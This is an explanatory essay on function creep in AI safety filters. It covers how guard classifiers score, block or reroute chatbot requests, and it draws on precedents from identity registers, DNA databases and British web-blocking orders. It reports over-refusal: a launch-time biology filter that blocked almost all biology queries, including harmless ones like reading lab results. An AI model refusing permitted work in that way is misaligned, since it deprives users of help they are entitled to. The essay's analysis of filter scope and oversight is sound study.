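# Function creep in AI safety filters and the cost of scope expansion

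## What a safety filter does and what function creep means

A safety filter is software around an AI model that checks requests or answers against a policy and then blocks, reroutes, logs or allows them. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run these filters because a model's own training does not reliably stop it from helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. Most filters use classifiers, smaller models that score how likely a text or image is to belong to a category such as weapons or self-harm. Some classifiers, called guard models, are language models trained to do this scoring, often with the policy itself as part of their input. A filter's taxonomy is the list of categories it detects.

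Function creep is a gradual, hard-to-notice change in what a system is for. The term predates AI filters and is familiar from the study of databases and surveillance, where critics have applied it to identity cards, cameras and web-blocking systems. It is relevant to AI filters because the software that screens for weapons can also screen for copyrighted lyrics, political topics or remarks about the company's brand, and because people who had no part in its design can use its records. A filter's purpose and scope can therefore change separately. Its purpose is why it exists and whom it should protect, while its scope includes its categories, its thresholds, the products it runs on and how people use its records.

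### One request, step by step

Suppose a parent pastes a child's blood test into a chatbot and asks which infections could explain the high white cell count. The chatbot runs on Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic released in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the chatbot's safety filter reviews everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

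An input classifier turns this material into a score, usually an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. A linear probe can compute the score with little extra computation by reusing the numbers that the main model produces internally as it processes text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give the calculation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as p = σ(w·ψ + b). The probe multiplies the internal values ψ by learned weights w and adds a constant b, and the function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers average the sum over a run of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) so that one odd word does not flag a whole conversation.

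If the request passes, the model starts its answer and an output check runs while the text appears. Anthropic's earlier design scored the answer without the request. Cunningham and colleagues use a single "exchange classifier" for both checks. It scores the request first, then scores the answer in batches together with the request, because some answers look harmless without it.

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold above which the filter acts. In several of these experiments, the team set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. That rate reflected a judgement about how much refusal users would tolerate, not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous text. The team also arranged classifiers in two stages. In one version, a classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic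 to one that used more, and only the second could cause a refusal. The final system, which ran beside the live service without acting on it, flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for its 2025 predecessor. Those rates are for a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are little help in predicting what a filter with twenty other categories would do.

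Applications handle content that scores above the threshold in different ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available guard model that outputs a safe-or-unsafe verdict, a main category, a confidence score for that category and any other categories that apply. An application can then block a request flagged with high confidence as seeking help with a cyberattack, and send one flagged with low confidence as seeking regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

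Fable 5 mostly handles flagged requests with a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. The parent would see a notice of the switch and an answer labelled with the other model's name. Software developers who call the model directly get a refusal code, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The model's own refusals carry the same code, so developers can tell that a classifier was responsible only from the category, which can be missing.

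The filter can also keep a flag, a record that a request or answer crossed the threshold, which may lead to action against the user. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company sends users warnings when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy. Suspension and termination are more severe measures. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals between January and June 2025. The total covers bans under the whole usage policy, so it doesn't show how many began with a classifier. Account information can also influence the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the factors the company considers as it refines that model's filter.

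### Wrong blocks and missed harms

The parent's question is harmless under a policy against biological weapons, so flagging it is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the filter lets through a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. Over-refusal means blocking or degrading answers to requests that are harmless under the stated policy. This includes a fallback, because the parent gets an answer from a weaker model.

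A filter can have a low false positive rate even though most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so about eleven in twelve of its roughly 1,090 flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. This may be acceptable if the filter only switches models. It is more serious if somebody treats the flag as evidence about the person.

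Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones slip past. At launch the margin was so wide that the filter blocked almost all biology queries. The company said its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses with advice from experts. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about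 85%, and it expected everyday uses such as interpreting lab results to benefit.

Very little of this procedure is specific to biology. With different rules and another round of training, the same pipeline could detect song lyrics or criticism of a sponsor.

### Koops's definition and an objection to it

Scholars had used the term "function creep" for years without analysing it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

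A system's "proper activity" is what it ought to do, out of everything it could do. A classifier that scores messages for signs of nerve-agent synthesis could, with different training, score them for signs of union organising. Which of these jobs is proper depends on the purpose somebody has set for the system, not on the software itself.

A change is "transformative" when it alters the kind of thing the system does. Koops writes of change that looks linear but is non-linear. Suppose a filter has forty categories, all for types of weapons, and the company adds a forty-first for jokes about its chief executive. The taxonomy has grown by one category, as before, but the filter has taken on a different kind of task.

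In the definition, "imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", so the steps may be public. A company could announce every new category in its release notes, and the change would still be function creep if nobody acknowledged that the additions had altered what the filter was for. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the overtones of "creep", but on this reading the definition does not require concealment.

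"Contestable" follows from the other two conditions, hence the "therewith". If a system has changed in kind and nobody has said so, the people it affects have grounds to demand a discussion that has not taken place. They might lose the argument, since a contestable change can still be a good one.

This missing discussion also separates function creep from ordinary innovation. Innovators often give systems new functions, sometimes drastic ones. In Koops's account, creep causes concern both because of the change itself and because people have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs debate. If a company openly said that its weapons filter would now enforce record labels' copyrights, and explained why, it would change the filter's function without much creep, though users might still dislike the result.

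Function creep is also a practical worry. In *Security and Function Creep*, Schneier (2010) observes that security built for one purpose is often used for another that it does not suit. His example is the driver's licence, which began as proof that the holder could drive. In a filter, the threshold is likely to be the unsuitable part. A setting that accepts many wrong blocks to stop a biological weapon is hard to defend when the aim is to spare a sponsor embarrassment.

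Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, rejects the view behind Koops's definition and argues that algorithmic systems are "built to be repurposed". A system that controls workers' access to a site can also track attendance or check for face masks, and Kornweitz sees this flexibility as a core feature of the technology. Calling such changes "creep" treats a routine event as an anomaly and implies that the designers otherwise had everything under control. Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests usually decide what the original purpose was, and that whom this purpose left out may matter more than a deviation from it.

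The essay's main case is a problem for Koops's definition of function creep, which requires a change in a system's activity. The World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the recipient data. No system had changed its activity, so the case falls outside the definition, but the workers still had reason to be afraid.

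Kornweitz is right about the technology, and the retraining of the Fable 5 classifier is a good example, since moving the boundary mostly took a new rule text. But how often such changes happen does not settle whether they are acceptable, and Koops can still be right that some of them call for debate. Kornweitz also keeps the comparison on which the definition depends, because the essay describes function creep as use that departs from "what is considered its purpose". The objection does weaken the definition's reliance on "proper activity". Where a provider has said whom a filter protects and from what, as Anthropic did for biology, outsiders can compare later changes with that statement. If the only stated purpose is "safety", they have almost nothing to compare them with. The Syrian case points to a harm that begins before any reuse happens, when people merely expect reuse. That is a reason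 to look at trust separately, but it does not require a wider definition.

### When "safety" itself widens

The words in a vague purpose can also change meaning. Psychologists call one version of this concept creep, a term from a 2016 article by Nick Haslam. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes it as the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts, horizontally to new kinds of thing and vertically to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The concept later spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to online conduct, and vertically to unintentional or one-time acts.

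Haslam expected broader concepts to bring neglected suffering into view, but thought they might also trivialise severe harm or constrain expression. Formal criteria do not always loosen when a word's meaning broadens. Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies comparing diagnoses of the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. It found no general inflation of diagnoses, although some disorders, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded. Similarly, the broader use of "safety" does not prove that any particular classifier blocks more.

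Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe ones. They start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. These harms were mostly direct and physical, but included severe psychological injury. They find that the horizontal expansion has added systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or the erosion of democratic institutions, and existential risk from future AI. The vertical expansion has extended the term from death, burns and trauma to effects on emotional wellbeing, such as anxiety, loneliness and overdependence on a chatbot. Some researchers want safety benchmarks to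 include offensive language and sexual content for this reason.

The two authors decline to judge whether the widening is progress or regress. They think new technology drives much of it, because AI systems can cause harms that older machines could not. They see benefits in broader risk management and more explicit arguments about which harms a developer has considered. The drawbacks they name are disputes within the field and the danger that a term that covers everything becomes "operationally meaningless".

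The evidence consists of selected passages from government papers, research articles and institutes' reports. It shows that prominent people use the word "safety" broadly, but not how fast usage changed. Fearnley and Habli also chose engineering at large as their baseline, rather than an earlier state of AI research, and they acknowledge that part of the shift they describe is a change of context. The evidence is not about deployed filters, but it suggests how function creep could go unnoticed in one. A company can keep saying "this filter keeps people safe" for years while the list of things the filter blocks grows. Biological weapons clearly fall within even the old engineering meaning of safety.

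### Three kinds of change

A filter can expand its coverage without changing its purpose. Suppose a filter protects the public from chemical weapons. Tests show that a new model can help with a class of toxins that earlier models could not help with, so the company adds toxins to the filter's taxonomy. More chemistry students are now blocked. They may rightly complain that the filter is too broad or that the tests were poor, but the filter's purpose has not changed. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a public administration paper, makes a similar distinction between function creep, in which a system outgrows its mandate, and directional change within an unchanged institutional purpose. Fable 5's biology filter fits this category both at its broadest and after the August cut, because the stated danger stayed the same.

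Suppose the company now gives the filter a new purpose by adding a category for unflattering remarks about its business partners. The pipeline, thresholds and notice to the user stay the same, but the filter, which used to protect the public, now also protects a commercial relationship. This change in the filter's proper activity may be function creep, depending on whether the company acknowledges the new purpose or labels it "safety" like the rest. Intermediate cases will be hard to classify. If a filter against self-harm starts to intervene in ordinary sadness, whether it has extended its coverage or acquired a new purpose depends on how its makers first described what it was for.

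A new use of a filter's flags may also count as function creep, even if the filter detects the same things as before. Suppose a chatbot records self-harm flags so that it can show users a helpline number, and the company later sells the records to a life insurer, which uses them to set premiums. The classifier still flags the same messages at the same threshold, but records kept to help users are now used against them. The proper activity of the whole system, including its records, has therefore changed. This kind of function creep is probably the harder one to spot, because an outsider who compared the published taxonomy before and after the sale would find no difference.

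## How identity, camera, database and web-blocking systems gained new purposes

Governments and companies ran identity registers, camera networks and blocking lists long before chatbots had safety classifiers, and many of these older systems gained new purposes. Because public bodies were usually involved, it is often possible to find out who asked for a change and who agreed to it. Sometimes a parliament or a court approved the new purpose. In other cases officials began using the system differently, and approval came years later or not at all.

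### Identity registers

In September 1939 the British Parliament passed the National Registration Act, which created a register of civilians and an identity card that police could demand to see. The government wanted the register to direct people into war service, run food rationing and protect national security.

The register stayed in use after the war, and more of the government came to rely on it. The new National Health Service used its numbers to enrol patients, and police officers routinely asked motorists for their identity cards. Opponents of later identity schemes often say that the register's three original purposes had grown to thirty-nine by 1950. In other versions of the claim, thirty-nine is the number of government agencies that used the register. Several agencies can share one purpose, so the figure is better evidence of wide use than of thirty-six new purposes.

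In December 1950 a policeman named Harold Muckle stopped a London motorist, Clarence Willcock, and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused, and magistrates convicted him. In *Willcock v Muckle* (1951) the High Court upheld the conviction because the National Registration Act was still in force. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. He said Parliament had passed the Act for wartime security, and that using it this way in peacetime tended to turn law-abiding people into lawbreakers. The government abolished the card in February 1952, but the health service kept using the register's numbers.

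India's Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, has gained new uses and lost some of them. The government launched the programme in 2009 to give people without documents proof of identity and to reduce fraud in welfare payments. A 2016 Act gave it a legal basis, mainly for subsidies and benefits. In 2017 the government also told people to link their numbers to tax records, bank accounts and mobile phone subscriptions. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Act by four to one and let the welfare and tax uses continue. It struck down compulsory linking for bank accounts and phones, along with a provision that had let private companies require Aadhaar checks by contract.

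Parliament restored some of these uses in 2019 by allowing banks and telephone companies to accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteered it. In January 2025 the government widened access again by amending rules rather than passing an Act. Private bodies can now check identities through Aadhaar for services in the public interest if a ministry approves their application. The 2018 ruling had removed particular uses but left the database and the checking service in place, so the government only had to authorise new users.

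### Cameras, fingerprints and DNA

London's congestion-charge cameras gained a new purpose without any change to the equipment. Transport for London began charging drivers to enter the centre in February 2003, using cameras that read number plates to identify those who had not paid. Police could request records case by case. In July 2007, weeks after two failed car bombings in London, the Home Secretary signed a certificate exempting Transport for London and the Metropolitan Police from parts of data protection law. The police could then receive the plate data in bulk and in real time, but only for national security. Parliament did not vote on the change. After a public consultation in 2014, the mayor let the police use the cameras for ordinary crime as well.

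Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, expanded more slowly and formally. It began operating in January 2003 to help governments determine which country should handle an asylum claim. Interior ministers wanted the police to have access too. The European Commission proposed this in 2009, dropped it in 2010 and proposed it again in 2012. The EU's legislators agreed in 2013, and from July 2015 police could search the database when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, after checking their national records. A further regulation in 2024 extended Eurodac's purpose to controlling irregular migration generally and lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting from fourteen to six. Elected bodies approved each step, but the asylum seekers whose fingerprints were at stake had no vote in those elections.

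Danish police began using their DNA database to investigate burglaries before the law was changed to cover them. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces the history of the database, which the Danish parliament set up in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had never come up in six years of political debate. That autumn, officers on the island of Bornholm were struggling with a wave of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could recover DNA from traces of saliva, and burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind. The law did not let police register known burglars, but the officers found a loophole that let them register unidentified DNA profiles from any crime scene. They stored these profiles and compared each new suspect's blood sample with them, without adding the suspect to the database.

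Early in 2001 one suspect matched four stored profiles and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other police districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined, and Copenhagen police were using the same loophole against cannabis dealers. In 2005 Parliament approved what the police were already doing by expanding the database to cover burglars, dealers and most other people charged with offences punishable by imprisonment.

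Bøge and Lauritsen use the case to argue that surveillance spreads through people's efforts rather than by its own momentum. In their account, somebody has to take up a technology and bring the law, equipment and people into line, and the attempt can fail. Their second example is the plan to connect all the EU's police DNA databases. Seven countries signed a treaty in the German city of Prüm in 2005, and the network was due by August 2011. Some countries had no database, others could not get a parliamentary majority, and much of the software was incompatible. Comparing partly compatible profiles also risked false matches. Five years after the deadline, the network still worked only in part, held back more by technical incompatibility than by any legal limit.

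### How one exception justifies the next

The Danish police relied on a gap in the law, while Swedish legislators changed the law, and each change made the next easier to defend. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes the Swedish history in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), drawing on a study of legislative documents from 1945 to 2013.

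In the early 1970s Sweden allowed its security service to tap the phones of suspected terrorists whom it could not deport because they would face persecution abroad. The power covered at most about three people a year. Legislators admitted that it departed from normal legal safeguards and accepted it only because the group was so small. Two official inquiries in the late 1980s considered extending such powers to more people and rejected the idea, even though one followed the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme.

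After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later ones in Madrid and London, the government returned to the idea. A 2007 Act gave the security service wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government argued that these were not a significant departure, citing the rules for people awaiting deportation. Legislators had accepted those rules as an exception because they were narrow, but the government now used them as a precedent for a broad rule. A 2012 law then let police obtain records of people's communications and past locations without a court's permission. The information had to be particularly important for dealing with serious crime, but the law did not specify how strongly police had to suspect the person.

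Naarttijärvi distinguishes this growth from what he calls "safeguard rollbacks", in which a system's purpose stays much the same but its protections weaken. His main example is Sweden's interception of fibre-optic cables. When it was authorised in 2008, public anger led the government to keep the police from directing the collection. In 2013 legislators let the police direct it, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 legislators judged that condition impractical and replaced it with a ban on using the intelligence in such investigations. Because these changes are technical and attract little attention, Naarttijärvi suggests tracking them separately from trends in how many people a system covers and how detailed a picture it gives of each.

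### Cleanfeed and the film studios

Web blocking is the closest precedent for an AI safety filter, because it also checks a request and decides whether to let it through. Before 2004, internet providers responded to calls to block illegal sites by saying that the technology was not available and that filtering would not be economically feasible (Collier, 2004, *BT to block child porn*). The Register's *BT's modest plan to clean up the Net* (2004) also described the view that such blocking was beyond existing technology as conventional wisdom.

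BT, Britain's largest internet provider, then built Cleanfeed, which blocked websites that the Internet Watch Foundation, a body funded by the industry and the EU, had listed for child abuse images. According to Pinsent Masons' *BT to block access to child porn sites*, the Home Office, the interior ministry, supported the trial. Neither a statute nor a court order required Cleanfeed. Blocking began on 21 June 2004. In August, the digital rights group EDRi complained in *Euro ISPA warns against BT web block-list* (2004) that BT had not disclosed which sites it blocked or exactly how.

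Cleanfeed checked requests in two stages, much like the paired classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The High Court later outlined the process in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014). The first stage checked only the IP address of the computer that a customer was trying to reach. If that computer hosted anything on the list, the system sent the request to a second stage, which checked the full web address and blocked only the listed pages. Most traffic never reached the second stage, and harmless sites that shared a computer with a blocked one stayed available.

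People saw from the start that web blocking could gain new purposes. The Irish legal commentator McIntyre recalls in *Newzbin2* (2011) that BT said in 2004 it "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great. The company also thought that copyright holders were unlikely to sue it. Two years later, the law professor Lilian Edwards was more pessimistic in *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed* (2006). The Home Office wanted every broadband provider to block the sites on the list by the end of 2007 and hinted at legislation if they did not. It had also admitted that it had considered asking providers to block sites that "glorified terrorism", before Parliament made such material a crime. Edwards argued that because the list was secret and the operators were private, the state could add almost anything without a new law or a court ruling.

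The new purpose came through a public court case. Newzbin was a website whose paying members used it to find pirated films on Usenet, an old network of discussion boards. In 2010 the High Court found that it infringed copyright on a large scale. It closed, and a copy called Newzbin2 soon appeared under new owners outside the court's reach. Six film studios then asked the court to make BT block the site using Cleanfeed, the system that already blocked child abuse images. They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which lets the court issue an order against a service provider that knows others are using its service to infringe copyright. Meale (2011) notes in *NewzBin2* that the section dated from 2003, before Cleanfeed began, but no rights-holder had yet used it successfully.

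A film industry representative, quoted by McIntyre, said BT was chosen as the defendant because it was "the largest and already has the technology in place". BT argued that its customers were using Newzbin2, not BT's service, to infringe copyright, that it lacked knowledge of particular infringements, and that European law forbade the order. It also warned that other rights-holders would flood it with requests and that users could easily get around the block. In the High Court case *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC* (2011), Mr Justice Arnold rejected all of these arguments. He expected rights-holders to concentrate on the worst offenders because each case was expensive, and he thought the block worthwhile even if it stopped only a minority of users.

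Cleanfeed mattered most in Arnold's answer to BT's argument about freedom of expression. European human rights law allows a restriction only if its basis in law is clear enough for people to foresee what it will require. Arnold said the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution" which BT already used for another purpose. By the hearing, BT had been blocking for seven years and could hardly repeat the old objection that it was impractical. BT accepted that the order was feasible and had not suggested that the cost was excessive.

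McIntyre concludes that BT "shot itself in the foot" and that function creep was inevitable once Cleanfeed had proved the concept. The first claim is better supported than the second. Parliament had given the court its power independently of Cleanfeed, and the studios might have won even against a provider with no blocking system. But they would have had to show that building one was reasonable, which they did not need to do with BT because it already had Cleanfeed. McIntyre is also right that BT could no longer simply switch the system off. By 2011 the government expected providers to block the abuse list, and cancelling Cleanfeed to escape a copyright claim would have meant abandoning the purpose BT had built it for.

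BT did not appeal (Prosser, 2011, *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site Providing Links*). The final order came in October 2011. *Will LBT be blocked?*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, noted that this order expressly let BT comply by using Cleanfeed, even though outsiders did not believe the system used the inspection method the order described.

### From films to watches and medicines

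After 2011 the internet providers stopped opposing copyright orders and negotiated only over the wording, so judges decided most applications without a hearing. By October 2014 film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained orders against about forty sites. Then Richemont, which owns the luxury brands Cartier and Montblanc, asked the court to make the five largest providers block six websites that sold counterfeit goods.

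Blocking websites to protect trade marks was a new purpose, and it had no equivalent of section 97A. European law required countries to make such orders available, but Parliament had passed nothing to implement the requirement. Arnold held that he did not need a specific statute, because the High Court had a general power to grant injunctions wherever it was "just and convenient". A legislature had approved the idea of blocking for copyright, but in Britain a judge extended it to trade marks.

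The argument about cost had also changed. Arnold observed that the providers already had the technology and had made much of the investment for other reasons, in particular to block child abuse images and offer parental controls. The extra cost of one more order was therefore small. The providers replied that he should consider the total cost. Richemont alone had identified about 239,000 potentially infringing sites and confirmed 46,000 of them. Arnold agreed that the cumulative burden was what mattered and said these numbers caused him considerable concern, but after some hesitation he granted the orders.

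The providers' evidence shows that only some of the growth in blocking came from reusing existing systems. BT first used Cleanfeed for copyright orders and later added a second system, which also ran its parental controls. TalkTalk kept its child abuse filter separate and used its parental-control equipment against piracy. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a system used only to enforce copyright orders. Companies also built new systems once courts had accepted blocking as an ordinary duty of internet providers.

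Later evidence suggested that blocking had some effect. Traffic analysis by the rights-holders' expert found that British use of blocked film and television sites had fallen by 71%, while use of the same sites elsewhere had risen by 28%. Many British users had moved to other pirate sites, but total British use of pirate sites had still grown less than use abroad. The orders also led to unrelated sites being blocked. In August 2013 a mistaken notice caused BT and Virgin to block several for days, including the site of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine.

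Arnold attached new limits to the trade mark orders. He added a "sunset clause", provisionally two years, after which an order would lapse unless the providers agreed to continue it or the court renewed it. Customers could ask the court to change or cancel an order, and the page they saw when a site was blocked had to name the company that had obtained the order. This notice made the trade mark orders more open than the original filter. According to *Cleanfeed*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, BT's system had returned an ordinary "not found" error for pages on the abuse list, so users did not know the pages were blocked.

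Four years later, the UK Supreme Court's *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) changed who paid for complying with blocking orders. The judges reasoned that rights-holders sought these orders in their own commercial interest, so they should cover an innocent provider's reasonable costs of complying. Rights-holders therefore had to pay for each added use of the blocking systems, but not for building them. BT and EE had already dropped their claim for the cost of the systems themselves. Wiggin's *Cartier v BT* reports the court's observation that most if not all of the cost of buying and managing those systems "would be incurred in any event".

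Blocking was next extended to medicines in October 2025, when the High Court ordered providers to block four sites that sold counterfeit or unlicensed versions of Novo Nordisk's weight-loss and diabetes drugs. Mr Justice Mellor gave his reasons in May 2026, in *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (2026). According to CMS's *Pulling no punches*, he held that the power to order blocking was not confined to intellectual property and that any form of wrongdoing could suffice. The medicines regulator had failed to get the sites taken down and had asked Novo Nordisk for help. The providers did not object. This use is easier to defend than the protection of luxury watches, because the danger to buyers was serious and the order kept a two-year limit, but the legal principle is much broader than this case.

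Expense had been the main limit on the growth of blocking. In 2014, an unopposed copyright application cost film studios about £14,000 per website. At that rate, applying to block all of Richemont's 46,000 confirmed sites would have cost about £640 million. Recent orders have eased this limit. In June 2026, another judge allowed Novo Nordisk to "self-certify" further sites for blocking without returning to court, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *UK court weighs in to stop counterfeit pharmaceuticals*. In May, the High Court had also simplified the process for blocking piracy services that change their names or addresses. ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026) reports that copyright blocking by then covered hundreds of sites, or thousands counting copies and proxies.

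Edwards's forecast was half right. The blocking systems did gain purposes unrelated to child abuse, but the Internet Watch Foundation's list, which she feared the state would quietly extend, was still a list of child abuse images when Arnold described it in 2014. The new purposes were added through separate lists, mostly under public, reasoned court judgments. The copyright and trade mark orders fit Koops's definition of function creep less well than their reputation suggests, because the court openly acknowledged and debated the change of purpose. The overall sequence got less attention, because each hearing dealt with one further step and took the earlier ones as settled.

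### Purposes that people cut back

In 2010, Parliament passed separate powers to block copyright-infringing websites. In August 2011, days after the Newzbin2 ruling, the government announced that it would not bring them into force, after a report from the communications regulator, Ofcom, concluded that they would not be effective. This reversal changed little in practice because the courts were already using the older blocking power.

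A much larger cut followed the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* in December 2008. A law passed in 2001 had allowed police in England and Wales to keep DNA and fingerprints from people who were never convicted. One of the two applicants, S, was eleven when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and he was later acquitted. The judges unanimously found that this "blanket and indiscriminate" power violated the right to private life. Parliament changed the rules in 2012, and by the following year the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles. Reversing the policy had taken a long lawsuit and then more than four further years.

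In March 2020, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which users had been near each other, and assured the public that it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021, a minister told Parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary law of criminal procedure, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a government bill in early February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse of the data an offence. The law still allowed a second use that the public had not been told about when the app was launched.

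### What carries over to AI filters

The argument about cost applies directly to AI filters. A company that already scores every request for signs of weapons work has the pipeline, the staff and the notices to users. If a record label or a government asks it to screen for something else, it cannot plausibly say that screening is impossible. Most of the extra work would be writing rules and retraining, as it was when Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter. The company would still have an objection that BT lacked, because each new category brings new errors. Cleanfeed only had to match addresses against a list, but a classifier has to learn what an infringing lyric looks like and tell it apart from quotation or parody.

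The Swedish idea of a safeguard rollback also applies to AI filters. A company could lower a filter's threshold, keep its flags for longer or remove a human reviewer without changing the taxonomy or the stated purpose. Someone who looked only for new categories would miss these changes, just as someone who counted only new Swedish surveillance laws would miss weaker safeguards in existing ones.

AI filters operate in a very different legal setting from these earlier systems. Danish police needed a loophole because a statute listed the crimes their database could be used for, and Lord Goddard could compare a traffic stop with the purpose of the 1939 Act. Few statutes define what an AI company's filter is for. The company normally writes the policy and can change it without asking a parliament or a judge. Nobody has to spend £14,000 on an application, and users have no right to challenge a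 block in court like the one Arnold gave BT's customers. In this respect AI filters today resemble Cleanfeed in 2004, when a private company ran a filter with official encouragement but no statutory basis. Unlike asylum seekers, who have no alternative to Eurodac, AI users can often switch to a competing model.

Software also removes the delays that slowed some of the older systems. Police first searched Eurodac six years after their access was first proposed, and incompatible databases were still holding up the Prüm network five years after its deadline. An AI company can deploy a retrained classifier overnight to every product that uses it. It could withdraw a category just as quickly, whereas Britain took four years to delete its DNA profiles. But Britain deleted those profiles because it had lost a court case, and in most countries no court or regulator has a clear power to make an AI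 company narrow its filter.

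## How new categories and house rules enter a filter

A filter can gain a new category in two ways. Its makers can add the category to a fixed taxonomy, collect examples and retrain the classifier. Or they can use a guard model that reads its policy as text, and add a few lines to that text. The second method also lets a business that uses the guard model write rules its makers never considered. Before either method became common, developers often borrowed a filter built for a different job.

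### Borrowed lists and scores

In 2019, Google researchers assembled C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. To clean it, they deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled the list to keep those words out of its search suggestions. A wrong match removed only one suggestion on the photo site, but it removed a whole page from C4.

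*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by content and found that only about 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Many of the others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian people. Using software that guesses a text's dialect, the researchers estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. Because the list filtered training data, not conversations, users saw no refusals to complain about.

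Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate their comment sections. It estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used it in *RealToxicityPrompts* to score text generated by language models, and the API became a common way to measure the safety of such models. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* uses it as a baseline for the company's own classifier. But a score for rudeness is a poor check on danger, because bomb-making instructions can be polite. Jigsaw is closing the service and has said it will end after 2026.

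### Lengthening a fixed taxonomy

Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* (2023) that reusing existing moderation tools was a reasonable start but not enough. They objected that these tools did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, that each enforced one fixed policy, and that developers could not retrain them. They also noted that Perspective API had no category for weapons or self-harm.

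Their alternative, Llama Guard, is an openly available guard model. Its first version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The team called this a sample taxonomy and described its subject as "potential legal and policy risks", so it covered more than physical dangers from the start. Each category needed examples, so Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. Of the prompts, 3,915 involved criminal planning and only 89 involved self-harm.

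Llama Guard 2 followed in April 2024 with eleven categories, which Meta lists in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Part of the increase came from reorganisation. For example, Meta separated violence from hate and gave child exploitation its own category. But specialised advice, privacy and intellectual property were new subjects. In July 2024, Llama Guard 3 brought the total to fourteen by adding defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a model run programs. Llama Guard 4 kept the same categories in April 2025.

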